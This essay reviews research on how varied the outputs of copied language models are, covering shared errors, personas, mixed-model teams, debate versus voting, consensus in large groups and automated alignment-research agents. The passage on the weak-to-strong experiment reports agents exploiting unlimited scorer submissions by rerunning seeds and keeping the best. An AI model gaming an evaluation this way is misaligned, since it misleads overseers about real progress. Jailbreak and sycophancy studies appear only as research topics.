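As one model generates more ideas, a smaller share of them are new. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 research ideas on each topic, and removing near-duplicates left only about 200. A model with 200 equally likely ideas would give a similar result. Its first 200 attempts would yield about 127 different ideas, its first 1,000 would yield 199, and the remaining 3,000 would add one. In practice, some ideas are much rarer than others, so the list keeps growing slowly. The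 count also depends on how similar two ideas must be to be treated as duplicates.

### Where the shared successes and failures come from

Copies have the same success rate on each question because their weights are identical, but this doesn't explain why the rates differ so sharply between questions, or why models from other companies fail on many of the same questions.

Some questions may be hard for everyone. Kohli tested this by sorting the items into three groups by how much the 100 annotators disagreed, then simulating judges that voted independently within each group. Difficulty in this sense explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel and an independent one with three groups, and 13.5% with ten. Goel and colleagues likewise found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. These results rule out difficulty for people as the main cause, but items on which people agree may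 still be hard for models.

Shared training data is a more promising explanation. Developers may draw on overlapping collections of text, including text that other models wrote. In Kim and colleagues' regression for the larger leaderboard, two models of average accuracy with different developers and architectures chose the same wrong answer about 40% of the time, 27 percentage points more than random guessing would produce. A common developer added 6.6 points and a common architecture 7.6, so most of the excess agreement occurs between models without an obvious family connection. Goel and colleagues also looked at Mamba, which differs from the transformer design used in most language models, and concluded that a new architecture may not be enough to make errors more diverse. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, shared errors persisted across training seeds, the random numbers that make one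 training run differ from the next.

These findings suggest that the repetition comes from what the models have in common, including their training data, but the evidence is indirect. Companies rarely disclose their training data, and Jiang and colleagues list shared data and model-written text only as possible explanations. To isolate the effect of training data, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on different text.

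Post-training can make copies repeat each other more often. After a model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further to give answers that people or automatic tests rate highly, which shifts probability towards the best-rated answer. The two copies that choose between continuations at 70% and 30%, for example, diverge 42% of the time. If post-training multiplies the odds of the favoured continuation by nine, the split becomes 95% to 5%, and the copies diverge only 9% of the time. The same process can raise ρ without changing average accuracy. If success rates on two tasks move from 0.9 and 0.1 to 1 and 0, a single copy still scores 50% on average, but ρ rises from 0.64 to 1 and coverage can no longer exceed 50%.

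Two findings support this account. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues in which one model's repeated outputs were more uniform after training on human preferences, and changing the sampling settings did not restore the variety. Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and shared errors was stronger in instruction-tuned models, which have had post-training, than in models without it. The link also exists in models without post-training, so post-training cannot be its only cause.

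Identical prompts also make copies repeat each other, but how much depends on the task. When Schaeffer and colleagues changed only the wording of the request, for instance by asking for a metaphor that most models would not produce, the share of the most common idea fell from 48% to about 34%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. On questions with a fixed answer, wording had less effect. Kohli obtained an effective number close to 2 with three different prompts, and in *SynthAVE* a new prompt for the same model added little compared with a model from another family. A long shared context may make copies more alike than a one-line request does, because every copy starts from the same notes and mistakes, but none of these experiments varied the length of the context.

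## What makes instances differ enough to be useful?

A difference between instances is useful if it changes which problems an instance can solve, or at least which mistakes it makes. Ten copies that word the same wrong argument in ten ways don't help the user. Developers can make instances differ by changing the token sampling, the context, or the weights. Only a partial ranking of these methods is possible, because few experiments compare several of them on the same tasks. In those that do, changing the model usually helps more than changing the prompt.

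### Sampling temperature

The easiest way to make copies differ is to raise the temperature. At temperature T, the software raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. For a 70-to-30 choice between continuations, the chance that two copies diverge rises from 42% at T = 1 to 44% at T = 1.2 and 48% at T = 2. The ranking of the tokens never changes, so the most likely token stays the same for all copies.

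Raising the temperature helps very unlikely tokens the most in relative terms, and many of them are mistakes. If one token has a probability of 0.1% and a single alternative has the rest, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.2 roughly triples the unlikely token's probability. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang and colleagues warn against random increases in temperature for this reason.

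### Personas and different models

A persona is an instruction such as "You are a careful logician". Yang and colleagues compared the effect of personas with that of changing the model, using seven reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. They used three small models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) in groups of 2 to 16 agents that either voted once or debated for four rounds.

| Group | Voters needed to match 16 identical ones | Best accuracy, voting | Debaters needed to match 16 identical ones | Best accuracy, debating |
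|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one prompt | 16 | 65.5% | 16 | 65.5% |
| One model, different personas | 8 | 66.0% | 12 | 66.1% |
| Different models, one prompt | 4 | 71.5% | 4 | 71.3% |
| Different models and personas | 2 | 76.9% | 2 | 77.4% |

Groups of identical agents improved little beyond about four agents, while mixed groups kept improving up to about eight. Personas alone added only about half a point to the best accuracy, but they added five or six points in groups that already had different models. It isn't clear why their effect was ten times as large there.

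The claim that two diverse agents match 16 identical ones is weaker for voting than it looks. If ties are broken at random, a vote between two agents is only as accurate as the two are on average, however different they are. The pair's lead must therefore come from something other than combining their votes, such as better individual answers or the way the software handles ties and missing answers. In debate, two agents can correct each other, and the mixed pair scored 67.9%, compared with 65.5% for 16 identical agents.

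The single-model rows are also averages over the three models, so although the mixed groups beat the average group of copies, they might not beat copies of the best model.

### Effective channels

Yang and colleagues explain their results with information theory. Let X be the question, Y the correct answer and Z everything the agents write. The entropy H(Y | X) measures, in bits, how uncertain the answer is to someone who has only the question. The agents' output cannot remove more uncertainty than there was to begin with:

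I(Z; Y | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, Z) ≤ H(Y | X)

If four answers are equally likely, the uncertainty is 2 bits, and even a thousand agents cannot supply more information than that about which answer is correct. The total is the sum of the information each agent adds to what earlier outputs already provided, so an agent that repeats the previous agent's output adds nothing.

This bound applies to any source of information, so it doesn't explain why copies level off sooner than mixed groups. The explanation depends on a further assumption, that a group has K effective channels, or independent lines of evidence, and that each one uncovers any missing piece of evidence with probability α. The uncertainty that remains is then at most

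(1 − α)^K × H(Y | X)

With α = 0.3, four channels leave at most 24% of the uncertainty and eight at most 6%. The formula has the same form as the one for coverage, with channels in place of attempts. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that real agents may depend on each other in more complicated ways. The framework's "uncertainty" must also be read loosely, because the text of an arithmetic problem determines its answer, so H(Y | X) is strictly zero.

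To estimate the number of channels without an answer key, Yang and colleagues convert each agent's output into an embedding and compute the similarity of every pair. They put the similarities into a matrix, divide it by the number of agents and find its eigenvalues λ, which add up to 1. The estimate is

K* = 2^H, where H = −Σ λ log₂ λ

K* is 1 if all the embeddings point the same way and equals the number of agents if they are unrelated. Two outputs with a similarity of 0.8 give eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1, so K* is 1.4 channels.

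On ARC, a set of school science questions, K* ranked the methods in the wrong order. Personas raised K* from 1.20 to 1.35, but voting accuracy rose only from 81.3% to 81.5%. Using different models raised K* only to 1.25, but accuracy rose to 83.8%. A persona probably changes an answer's style more than its errors, and embeddings reflect both. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy tended to be high where the correct answers were more varied than the wrong ones, but checking this requires an answer key, which K* was meant to make unnecessary.

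### Different information and tools

Copies with the same weights can know different things if they read different documents. Suppose ten copies each read a tenth of an archive, and the answer to a question is on one page. The copy that read that page can answer the question, while no amount of resampling from copies that hadn't read it would have produced the answer. A majority vote would discard that answer, so the group needs a way to recognise which copy has the evidence. Access to different tools can have a similar effect.

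Giving instances different tools is, in principle, a much stronger way to make them differ than giving them different personas. Yang and colleagues count tool access as a source of diversity, but their four set-ups varied only models and prompts, so they did not measure its effect.

### Assigned starting directions

Agents on long research tasks choose what to read and what to try, so an early nudge can affect days of work. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 on a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as intended. The agents had to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than the weak one, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from the correct answers.

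In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), each agent worked on its own virtual machine and shared findings and code with the others. Each was given a different, deliberately vague direction. One was told to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's inner workings, and another to think about reweighting the data. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 in seven days by tuning existing methods.

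A second team of nine received no directions. Its members could also share findings, and they soon concentrated on a few approaches such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own labels. Anthropic puts that team's score at almost triple the human score, or just under 0.7. The directions appear to have added more than 0.25 to the score, although only one team ran in each condition.

Vague directions also worked better than detailed ones. In development runs, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas in advance. Many again involved self-training, and many that sounded reasonable didn't work. Agents committed to an idea that didn't work wasted computing power they could have redirected after the first bad result.

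The score of 0.97 overstates how useful the methods are elsewhere. The agents could submit to the scoring server without limit, and some exploited this, for instance by trying many random seeds and keeping the best. On new data, the top method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was within the noise.

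A follow-up in August 2026 casts doubt on the value of starting directions. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran teams of five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 on ten faults in small models, such as deception and sycophancy (the habit of giving in to a user's opinion). The agents chose their own directions and shared a literature survey, a forum and a leaderboard. Each team worked for up to 48 hours. Anthropic reports that the teams closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the fault. Their methods varied little, and 98% of those proposed for sycophancy used the same published technique.

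For jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers, Chen and colleagues tested starting directions directly. They ran seven teams with no human idea, seven in which all five agents started from the same human idea, and seven in which each agent started from a different one. They then sorted the proposed methods into eight families and measured the variety in bits:

| | One shared idea | Five different ideas |
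|---|---|---|
| Variety at the start | 1.5 bits, like 2.8 equally common families | 1.9 bits, like 3.7 |
| Variety in the second half | about 0.4 bits, like 1.3 families | about 0.4 bits, like 1.3 families |

Teams given different human ideas lost their advantage within about 20 methods, in runs of around 150. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, but the difference was not statistically significant.

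The August result is better evidence than the April one because it comes from seven teams per condition rather than a single pair of teams. The two results may still be compatible. The August ideas were specific, and agents could abandon them for whatever approach led the leaderboard. If the approach that copies would all try first is good, pushing them elsewhere wastes attempts. Directions should help more when that first choice is poor, as self-training seems to have been in April.

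Chen and colleagues also tried letting an agent train a model only if an AI judge with web search found the proposed method surprising enough. The best method then closed 34% of the gap on sycophancy instead of 23%, while the result on power seeking stayed at 41%. In a separate audit with simulated conversations, the more original method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. Each result comes from a single run.

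### Separate populations in evolutionary search

In evolutionary search, a model rewrites the best programs found so far and a scorer selects which versions to keep. If all programs compete in one pool, variants of an early leader can fill it. Some systems therefore divide the pool into "islands", which develop separately and exchange programs only occasionally, so that a promising but slower line has time to improve. Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) periodically emptied the worse half of its islands and restarted them with good programs from the others. Its successor AlphaEvolve (2025) also draws on the island model.

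Wen and colleagues accept that evolutionary search can maintain diversity but object that it selects ideas only by their scores. If a training run fails because of a bad setting, the search may abandon the whole approach, while an agent could read the log, correct the setting and try again. They base this objection on preliminary development work. It concerns how to select ideas and leaves open how much separate populations contribute.

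### Hong and Page's theorem

A well-known argument for mixing problem-solvers, even weaker ones, comes from a 2004 paper by Lu Hong and Scott Page. In their model, each solver has its own rule for searching a set of possible solutions. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* explains that one solver improves the current solution until it gets stuck, then another takes over, and the group stops when no solver can find an improvement. According to *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, diverse teams of middling solvers could beat more uniform teams of top performers in this model.

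For example, suppose solutions A, B and C are worth 1, 2 and 3. The better solver can get from A to C but gets stuck at B, while the weaker solver can get from B to C but gets stuck at A. From a random starting point, the better solver averages 2.67 and the weaker one 2.33. Ten copies of the better solver still average only 2.67 because they all get stuck at B, whereas one of each solver working together always reaches C.

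The theorem assumes that no solver always finds the best solution, that for any other solution, some solver can improve it, and that one type of solver performs best. It also assumes a very large pool with many solvers of each type. The top performers in such a pool are all of the best type, while a large enough random group almost certainly contains every type. In the example, if both types are equally common, ten randomly chosen solvers are all the same type only 0.2% of the time.

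The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, calls Hong and Page's arguments fundamentally flawed and a misuse of mathematics. A reply, *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017), calls her objections incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, but finds considerable value in her discussion of the role of randomness. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) criticizes the theorem again and rejects Page's response to Thompson. It objects that the theorem depends on clones and their random selection, which it says have nothing to do with diversity or ability. It also derives the opposite result, that ability trumps diversity, from revised assumptions.

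The objection about clones is serious if the theorem is meant to guide hiring, since the ten best applicants are not identical. It is weaker for AI, because a developer can fill a team with copies of the best model. Those copies are still not exactly like the theorem's clones, because random sampling may get one copy past a point where another is stuck.

Other assumptions are harder to meet. The solvers must recognise every improvement, which amounts to having a perfect verifier, and for every imperfect solution, at least one solver in the pool must be able to improve it. Models from different developers often make the same mistakes, so a mixed team may have no solver that can improve a particular solution.

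Diversity also matters more on some problems than on others. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* explains that the best search rules tend to resemble each other except on very rugged problems, which have many peaks where a solver can get stuck. Random groups are therefore more diverse than groups of experts mainly when the problem is rugged and many search rules are available. Experiments with people have had mixed results. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* cites a study by Krause and colleagues that confirmed the prediction when people estimated the number of marbles in a jar, but not when they worked on an abstract statistical problem.

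### When copies of the best model win

A mixed team has to include at least one model besides the best one, and this can worsen its answers more than the variety improves them. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had several models answer a request, then had further models use those answers to write better ones. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares answers to everyday requests, a team of models with public weights scored 65.1%, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4 Omni.

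*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin et al., 2025) tested a simpler version of this method on the same benchmark. Six different models each gave one answer, and another call to one of them combined the answers. This scored 59.1%. With the same combining model but all six answers from the best model, WizardLM-2-8x22B, the score was 65.7%. A single WizardLM answer scored 53.1%, and the six models averaged 37%. Combining answers from different models was therefore better than using one answer from the best model, but worse than combining six answers from it.

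To separate the effects of quality and diversity, Li and colleagues analysed about 70 combinations of models and temperatures on each of three other benchmarks. Raising the average accuracy of the individual answers by one standard deviation added between 2.6 and 4.7 points to the combined result. Raising their diversity by one standard deviation added between 1.4 and 2.8 points, which was less than the gain from accuracy on every benchmark.

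A mixture of models can lose to copies of a single model even when the models are equally good individually. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B both scored about 66% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Six combined answers from Llama scored 71.3%, six from Qwen 69.0%, and three from each 70.7%. The mixture beat the average of the two single-model groups but lost to the Llama group. Yang and colleagues reported averages of this kind for their single-model groups, so their results don't contradict those of Li and colleagues.

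Separate fine-tuning, which means further training of a model on a particular kind of task, can produce larger differences than a prompt. Li and colleagues compared a general model with models specialised in code and in mathematics:

| Source of the answers | Knowledge (MMLU) | Code (CRUX) | Mathematics (MATH) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, general, one answer | 66.2% | 36.3% | 53.8% | 52.1% |
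| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, one answer | 60.9% | 49.5% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, one answer | 54.4% | 27.9% | 69.6% | 50.6% |
| Three answers from each of the two specialists, combined | 65.8% | 47.0% | 67.3% | 60.0% |
| Six answers from the best model for each benchmark, combined | 69.0% | 50.8% | 68.4% | 62.7% |

Qwen2-Math scores almost 16 points higher than the general Qwen model on mathematics and 12 points lower on general knowledge. The fourth row is the best of 13 mixtures, and it barely beat six answers from the coding model alone, which averaged 59.7%. The last row did better because the researchers knew which specialist suited which benchmark. A developer who can identify the type of problem should therefore send it to copies of the right specialist.

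Adding a different model can still help when more copies of the first would add little. After combining 30 answers from Qwen2-7B on MMLU, Li and colleagues raised the score by about 2 points by adding answers from Llama. Adding answers from DeepSeek-Coder, which scores about five points lower than Qwen on this test, lowered the combined score by more than 1.5 points. These models are all small or older, and current ones may combine answers better.

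In these experiments a model had to combine the answers, so bad answers could mislead it. With a reliable verifier, a bad attempt only wastes the computing power it used. Suppose that, in a set of 100 problems, a strong model has a 50% chance per attempt of solving each of 60 problems and never solves the other 40. A weaker model has a 30% chance on each of 40 problems, including 20 that the strong model never solves. Ten attempts per problem by the strong model solve about 60 problems, while five by each model solve about 75, even though the average success rate per attempt falls from 30% to 21%.

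## What does communication do to a group of copies?

Copies that read each other's work can pass on partial results and correct each other's mistakes. They can also settle on one approach before any of them has tried the alternatives. Both effects can be large.

In the first case, a proof needs two intermediate results, and each of ten copies has a 10% chance of finding each one. A copy that works alone has to find both, so the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is just under 10% (1 − 0.99^10). If the copies share what they find, the group needs only one copy to find each result, and the chance rises to 42%. In the second case, only one of two approaches works, and each copy has a 30% chance of picking it. If the ten copies don't communicate, the chance that at least one tries it is 97%. If all ten follow whichever approach the first copy announces, the chance falls to 30%.

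In the first case, the copies exchange partial results that others can build on. Most experiments on communication instead use short questions, in which the copies exchange opinions about the whole answer.

### Debate compared with voting

In multi-agent debate, each copy answers a question, reads the other copies' answers and reasoning, and then answers again. After a few rounds, the software usually takes a vote. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), which proposed the method, reported that it outperformed a single model on six tests of reasoning and knowledge. That comparison doesn't show whether the discussion helped, because a vote without discussion might also outperform a single model.

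Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the two effects. They gave seven tests to groups of five copies of a small model and averaged the accuracy:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Five copies, vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of debate, every copy reads all the others | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of the same | 70.5% | 67.6% |
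| Two rounds, every copy reads only some of the others | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Two rounds, a central agent combines the answers | 65.5% | 60.9% |

Voting without debate had the best average for both models, and longer debates did worse than short ones when every copy read all the others. For Qwen, though, voting beat two rounds of full debate only because of a simple arithmetic test, on which voting scored 99% and debate 76%. Both averaged about 73% on the other six tests. For Llama, voting still leads the best form of debate by about two points when the arithmetic test is excluded.

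Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model in which a copy's belief works like a tally. Suppose the tally is 4 for the right answer and 6 for a wrong one, so the copy gives the right answer 40% of the time. It reads five answers from copies with the same tally and adds them to its own. On average, two of the five are right, so the new tally is 6 to 9, which is still 40%. A single debate may raise or lower the copy's belief in the right answer, but the expected value stays the same, which makes the process a martingale.

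Talking before a vote can make the vote less accurate even if the average belief doesn't change. If five independent voters are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time. If they first talk until they all agree, and each is still right 60% of the time, the vote is also right only 60% of the time.

The tally model assumes that copies count answers and ignore the reasons for them. If sound arguments persuade more often than unsound ones, debate should raise the average belief in the right answer. Consistent with this, Choi and colleagues improved debate by giving correct answers more influence than misleading ones.

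In practice, the result depends on the model and the task. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate. For groups of three copies, accuracy changed as follows:

| Three copies of | Common-sense questions | General knowledge (MMLU) | Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 44.4% → 39.4% | 33.6% → 24.4% | 43.6% → 46.4% |
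| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |

The changes for GPT-4o-mini, the strongest of the three models, are small enough to be noise. Wynn and colleagues also tested seven mixed groups. Debate lowered accuracy on the common-sense questions in all ten groups, while in mathematics it raised accuracy in six and lowered it in four. A group of one GPT-4o-mini and two Llamas gained 4.4 points in mathematics, and a group of one Llama and two Mistrals lost 12 points on MMLU. Agents often gave up a correct answer after reading the others' reasoning, and they tended to agree with flawed arguments instead of challenging them.

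### A law for the effective number of agents

Bertalanič and Fortuna measured how the variety of answers changes as a group grows. Kish's formula gives the effective number of agents for a fixed correlation. They let the correlation depend on the number of agents, as ρ = c × N^(−β), and divide the effective number by N to get the group's efficiency:

R(N) = N_eff / N = 1 / (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β))

They name the law after Maximilien Ringelmann, whose rope-pulling experiments showed that output per person falls as a group grows. In the formula, c sets the general level of the correlation and β how quickly it declines in larger groups. There are three regimes, shown here for c = 0.5:

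| Regime | 10 agents count as | 30 agents | 1,000 agents | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard ceiling, β = 0 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | never exceeds 1/c |
| Sublinear, β = 0.25 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 11 | grows like N^β / c |
| Linear, β = 1 | 6.9 | 20 | 667 | grows in proportion to N |

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B in groups of up to 30 copies, with smaller tests of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. The copies answered two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU-Hard and GPQA, and a set of word problems with numerical answers, GSM-Hard. They first answered independently and then revised twice. In the debate condition, each copy read the answers of all the others. Two control conditions used the same revision prompt but replaced the other copies' answers, one with the copy's own previous answer and the other with answers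 to different questions.

The effective number in these fits measures the variety of the final answers. Thirty copies count as six if their answers are as varied as an even split among six. On GSM-Hard, 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B gave these results:

| | Debate | Own previous answer | Irrelevant messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number, by variety of answers | 1.8 | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| Effective number, by correctness | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
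| Problems on which all 30 copies agree | 47% | 12% | 11% |
| Problems on which all 30 agree on a wrong answer | 26% | 3% | 2% |
| Accuracy of the vote | 26.4% | 28.2% | not reported |

Debate had a hard ceiling, with c = 0.57 and β close to 0. Both controls were sublinear, with c of about 0.33 and β of about 0.25. If the fitted curves held for 1,000 copies, far beyond the tested range, debate would still give the equivalent of about two answers and the controls between 16 and 20. Llama and Ministral showed the same contrast. On the multiple-choice questions, every condition had a hard ceiling, and 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B never gave the equivalent of more than 1.8 answers.

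The second row of the table applies Kish's formula to whether the copies were right. By that measure the controls gain little, because their additional answers were mostly different mistakes. The last rows better show the harm debate can do. On a quarter of the problems, all 30 debaters agreed on a wrong answer, so even a perfect verifier would have had no correct answer to choose.

A developer can estimate the ceiling without running a large group. Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted the law to groups of two, three and five copies, then predicted the variety for groups of 7 to 30, the largest size they tested. The average error was 5.5% for Qwen and 12% for Llama. Kish's formula with a constant correlation did almost as well, with errors of 8% and 14%, so the extra parameter β matters mainly where variety continues to grow.

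### A second look or a second opinion

On GSM-Hard, a single copy of Qwen2.5-7B was right 10% of the time, and adding copies hardly changed the accuracy of a vote on their first answers. After two revisions, the vote of 30 debating copies was right 26.4% of the time, compared with 28.2% for copies that reread only their own answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna conclude that the gain came from copies re-evaluating their answers and not from the content of other copies' messages. On all three sets of questions, debate and private revision differed by at most two percentage points, which could be chance.

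The condition with irrelevant messages supports this conclusion less directly, because the paper reports how varied the answers were but not how accurate. The main evidence is therefore the comparison with private revision.

Messages did correct some mistakes. In groups of ten on GSM-Hard, copies with a wrong answer adopted a correct majority answer 79% of the time, while copies with a correct answer switched to a wrong majority answer 24% of the time. On MMLU-Hard the figures were 89% and 60%. Correct majorities were more persuasive than wrong ones, especially in mathematics, where a reader can check a calculation. Yet private revision achieved about the same accuracy, and with 30 copies, debate used roughly 9 to 14 times as many input tokens because each copy had to read messages from 29 others.

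Two details of the set-up limit how far the conclusion generalizes. First, the prompt required each copy to state its final answer before its reasoning, so revision may have helped so much because it gave the copies their first chance to think before answering. Second, the software cut off every message at 120 tokens, fewer than 100 words. The finding that messages added nothing therefore applies to brief opinions from copies with the same information. A message containing a working program or a page from a document the recipient had not read might well have helped.

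### Peers multiplied by rounds

Bertalanič and Fortuna also derive a formula for how quickly a debate produces agreement. Suppose a copy disagrees with the group's most common answer and reads k other copies in each round. Each of them that holds the common answer converts the dissenter with probability a. When nearly everyone holds that answer, the dissenter survives one round with a probability of about (1 − a)^k and survives t rounds with a probability of (1 − a)^(kt). If ρ₀ is the agreement between copies at the start, the agreement after t rounds is about

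ρ ≈ 1 − (1 − ρ₀) × (1 − a)^(kt)

Only the product kt appears in the formula, so reading four peers for three rounds should have the same effect as reading two peers for six. Each copy reads 12 answers either way. If a = 0.05, both plans leave 54% of the original disagreement. A developer who wants to preserve variety would gain nothing by reducing the number of peers and increasing the number of rounds in proportion.

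In groups of ten on GSM-Hard, these two plans led to agreement between 0.66 and 0.69, as predicted. The rule was less accurate when copies read few answers in total or disagreed widely at the start, which is when the approximation behind it is weakest. On MMLU-Hard, different plans with the same product also gave similar results. However, agreement should have been higher after 12 messages than after two according to the formula, and it was not.

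The chance of conversion per message also varies, and evidently falls as more copies say the same thing. On GSM-Hard, 25% of dissenters moved to the most common first answer when they had four peers, and 41% did so with 29 peers. A constant chance per message would have raised the share to nearly 90%. The product rule therefore shouldn't be used to predict the behaviour of large groups from small ones.

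### Do these results apply to frontier agents?

More capable models gave even less varied answers. Thirty debating copies of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model counted as 1.2 on GSM-Hard, compared with 1.8 for the 7-billion version. Thirty copies of Gemini Flash-Lite counted as 1.04. For Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before it answers, the largest group tested was five, and five debating copies counted as 1.02 on MMLU-Hard.

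Some of this loss of variety is harmless. Qwen3-8B answered 87% of the questions correctly by itself, and copies that are usually right will usually agree. Variety falls to 1 both when every copy is right and when every copy makes the same mistake, so low variety is harmful only on problems that the model gets wrong. The strongest model in the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 97% on MMLU-Hard and 81% on GSM-Hard. Bertalanič and Fortuna predict that a team of copies this strong would count as barely more than one agent, but they tested the model only as a single agent.

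Mixed teams of Qwen, Llama and Ministral kept slightly more variety in debate. Thirty agents counted as 2.3 on GSM-Hard instead of 1.8, and as 1.3 on MMLU-Hard instead of 1.1. The improvement is small for a team drawn from three model families, and it did not remove the hard limit.

A small pilot used 30 programming problems, which are closer to the work of real agents. Ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B that debated wrote programs with as much variety as 1.9 distinct programs, compared with 3.7 for ten copies that each saw only their own code. Both groups solved 77% of the problems. When variety was measured by which tests the programs passed, the figures were 1.1 and 1.2, so the second group's extra variety was mostly in how the code was written.

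Unlike the debaters in these groups, frontier agents on long tasks can run each other's code, read different material and build on results over many hours, so they have more to gain from messages. But teams of agents also converged on a few approaches in Anthropic's experiments with long research tasks. Those teams shared their findings throughout, and Anthropic ran no teams that worked without communicating, so it is unclear how much of the convergence came from communication and how much from identical weights.

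### Consensus among a thousand copies

Convergence is useful when the group has to agree on something and which option it picks hardly matters, such as a file format. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) tested such a case with groups of up to 1,000 copies. Each copy started with one of two equally good opinions, assigned at random. The software then picked one copy at a time, showed it the opinions of all the others and asked it to choose again.

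For nearly all models, the probability of choosing the first opinion followed the curve

P = ½ × [1 + tanh(f × m)]

where m is the lead of the first opinion, as a share of the group, and f is what De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force. If 30 out of 50 copies hold the first opinion, m is 0.2. A copy with f = 1 then chooses that opinion 60% of the time, which merely reproduces the existing split, while a copy with f = 3 chooses it 77% of the time and so enlarges the majority. Below f = 1, the group stays divided. To reach full agreement in a reasonable time, it needs an f of about half the natural logarithm of N, which is 2.0 for 50 copies and 3.5 for 1,000.

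For most models, f also fell as the group grew, so each had a critical size above which agreement became practically impossible. This size was about 30 copies for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, although the largest GPT-4 Turbo group ran only once. At 1,000 copies, f for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold for agreement. The critical size tended to rise with a model's score on a general knowledge test. These models date from 2023 and 2024.

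Agreement here doesn't measure accuracy, because there was no right answer. To agree, the group usually has to amplify a majority that arose by chance. If one of the opinions had been wrong, a strong majority force could have led the whole group to adopt it, as happened to the debaters on GSM-Hard. A high critical size therefore helps a group coordinate but is a risk when the group has to judge what is correct.

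Agents that communicate don't always reach even simple agreement. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked agents to agree on a number by exchanging messages with everyone else in the group. None of the agents preferred any particular value. Agreement was unreliable even when all of them cooperated, and it became less reliable in larger groups. Most failures were timeouts and stalled discussions rather than agreement on a corrupted value. This doesn't contradict De Marzo and colleagues' result, because these agents, unlike theirs, had more than two options and all exchanged messages in the same round.

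### Sparse and dense networks

So far, almost every copy could read all the others. A developer can also restrict who reads whom, and a simulation by David Lazer and Allan Friedman (2007) suggests that this can improve a group's search. According to *Problem Complexity in Parallel Problem Solving* (2014), the simulated agents searched an NK landscape, a standard artificial problem. A solution is a string of N bits, and each bit's contribution to the score depends on K other bits. *Evolving Strategies for Competitive Multi-Agent Search* (2023) explains that the landscape has a single peak when K = 0 and becomes random, with many scattered peaks, when K = N − 1.

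In a well-connected group, the first good solution spreads quickly, and all agents may settle on it and miss better ones. In a sparsely connected group, it spreads more slowly, so distant agents keep exploring and may find a better solution, which then spreads too. Lazer and Friedman found that networks that spread information quickly reduced diversity and lowered average scores.

Winter Mason and Duncan Watts (2012) tested the prediction on people and found the opposite. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) describes the experiment and reanalyses its data. Groups of 16 people searched a map for the highest payoff over 15 rounds, and each person saw the choices and payoffs of three neighbours. The groups were arranged in eight networks with the same number of links but different path lengths, meaning the average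 number of steps between two members. Groups with shorter paths earned more, even on complex maps. Mason and Watts attributed the difference from the simulation to people copying their neighbours only partly and with some noise, which kept the group diverse while good solutions spread quickly. The evidence is not overwhelming, because the effect is clear across 232 individual games (p = 0.01) but not when He and colleagues compare the averages for the eight networks (p = 0.08).

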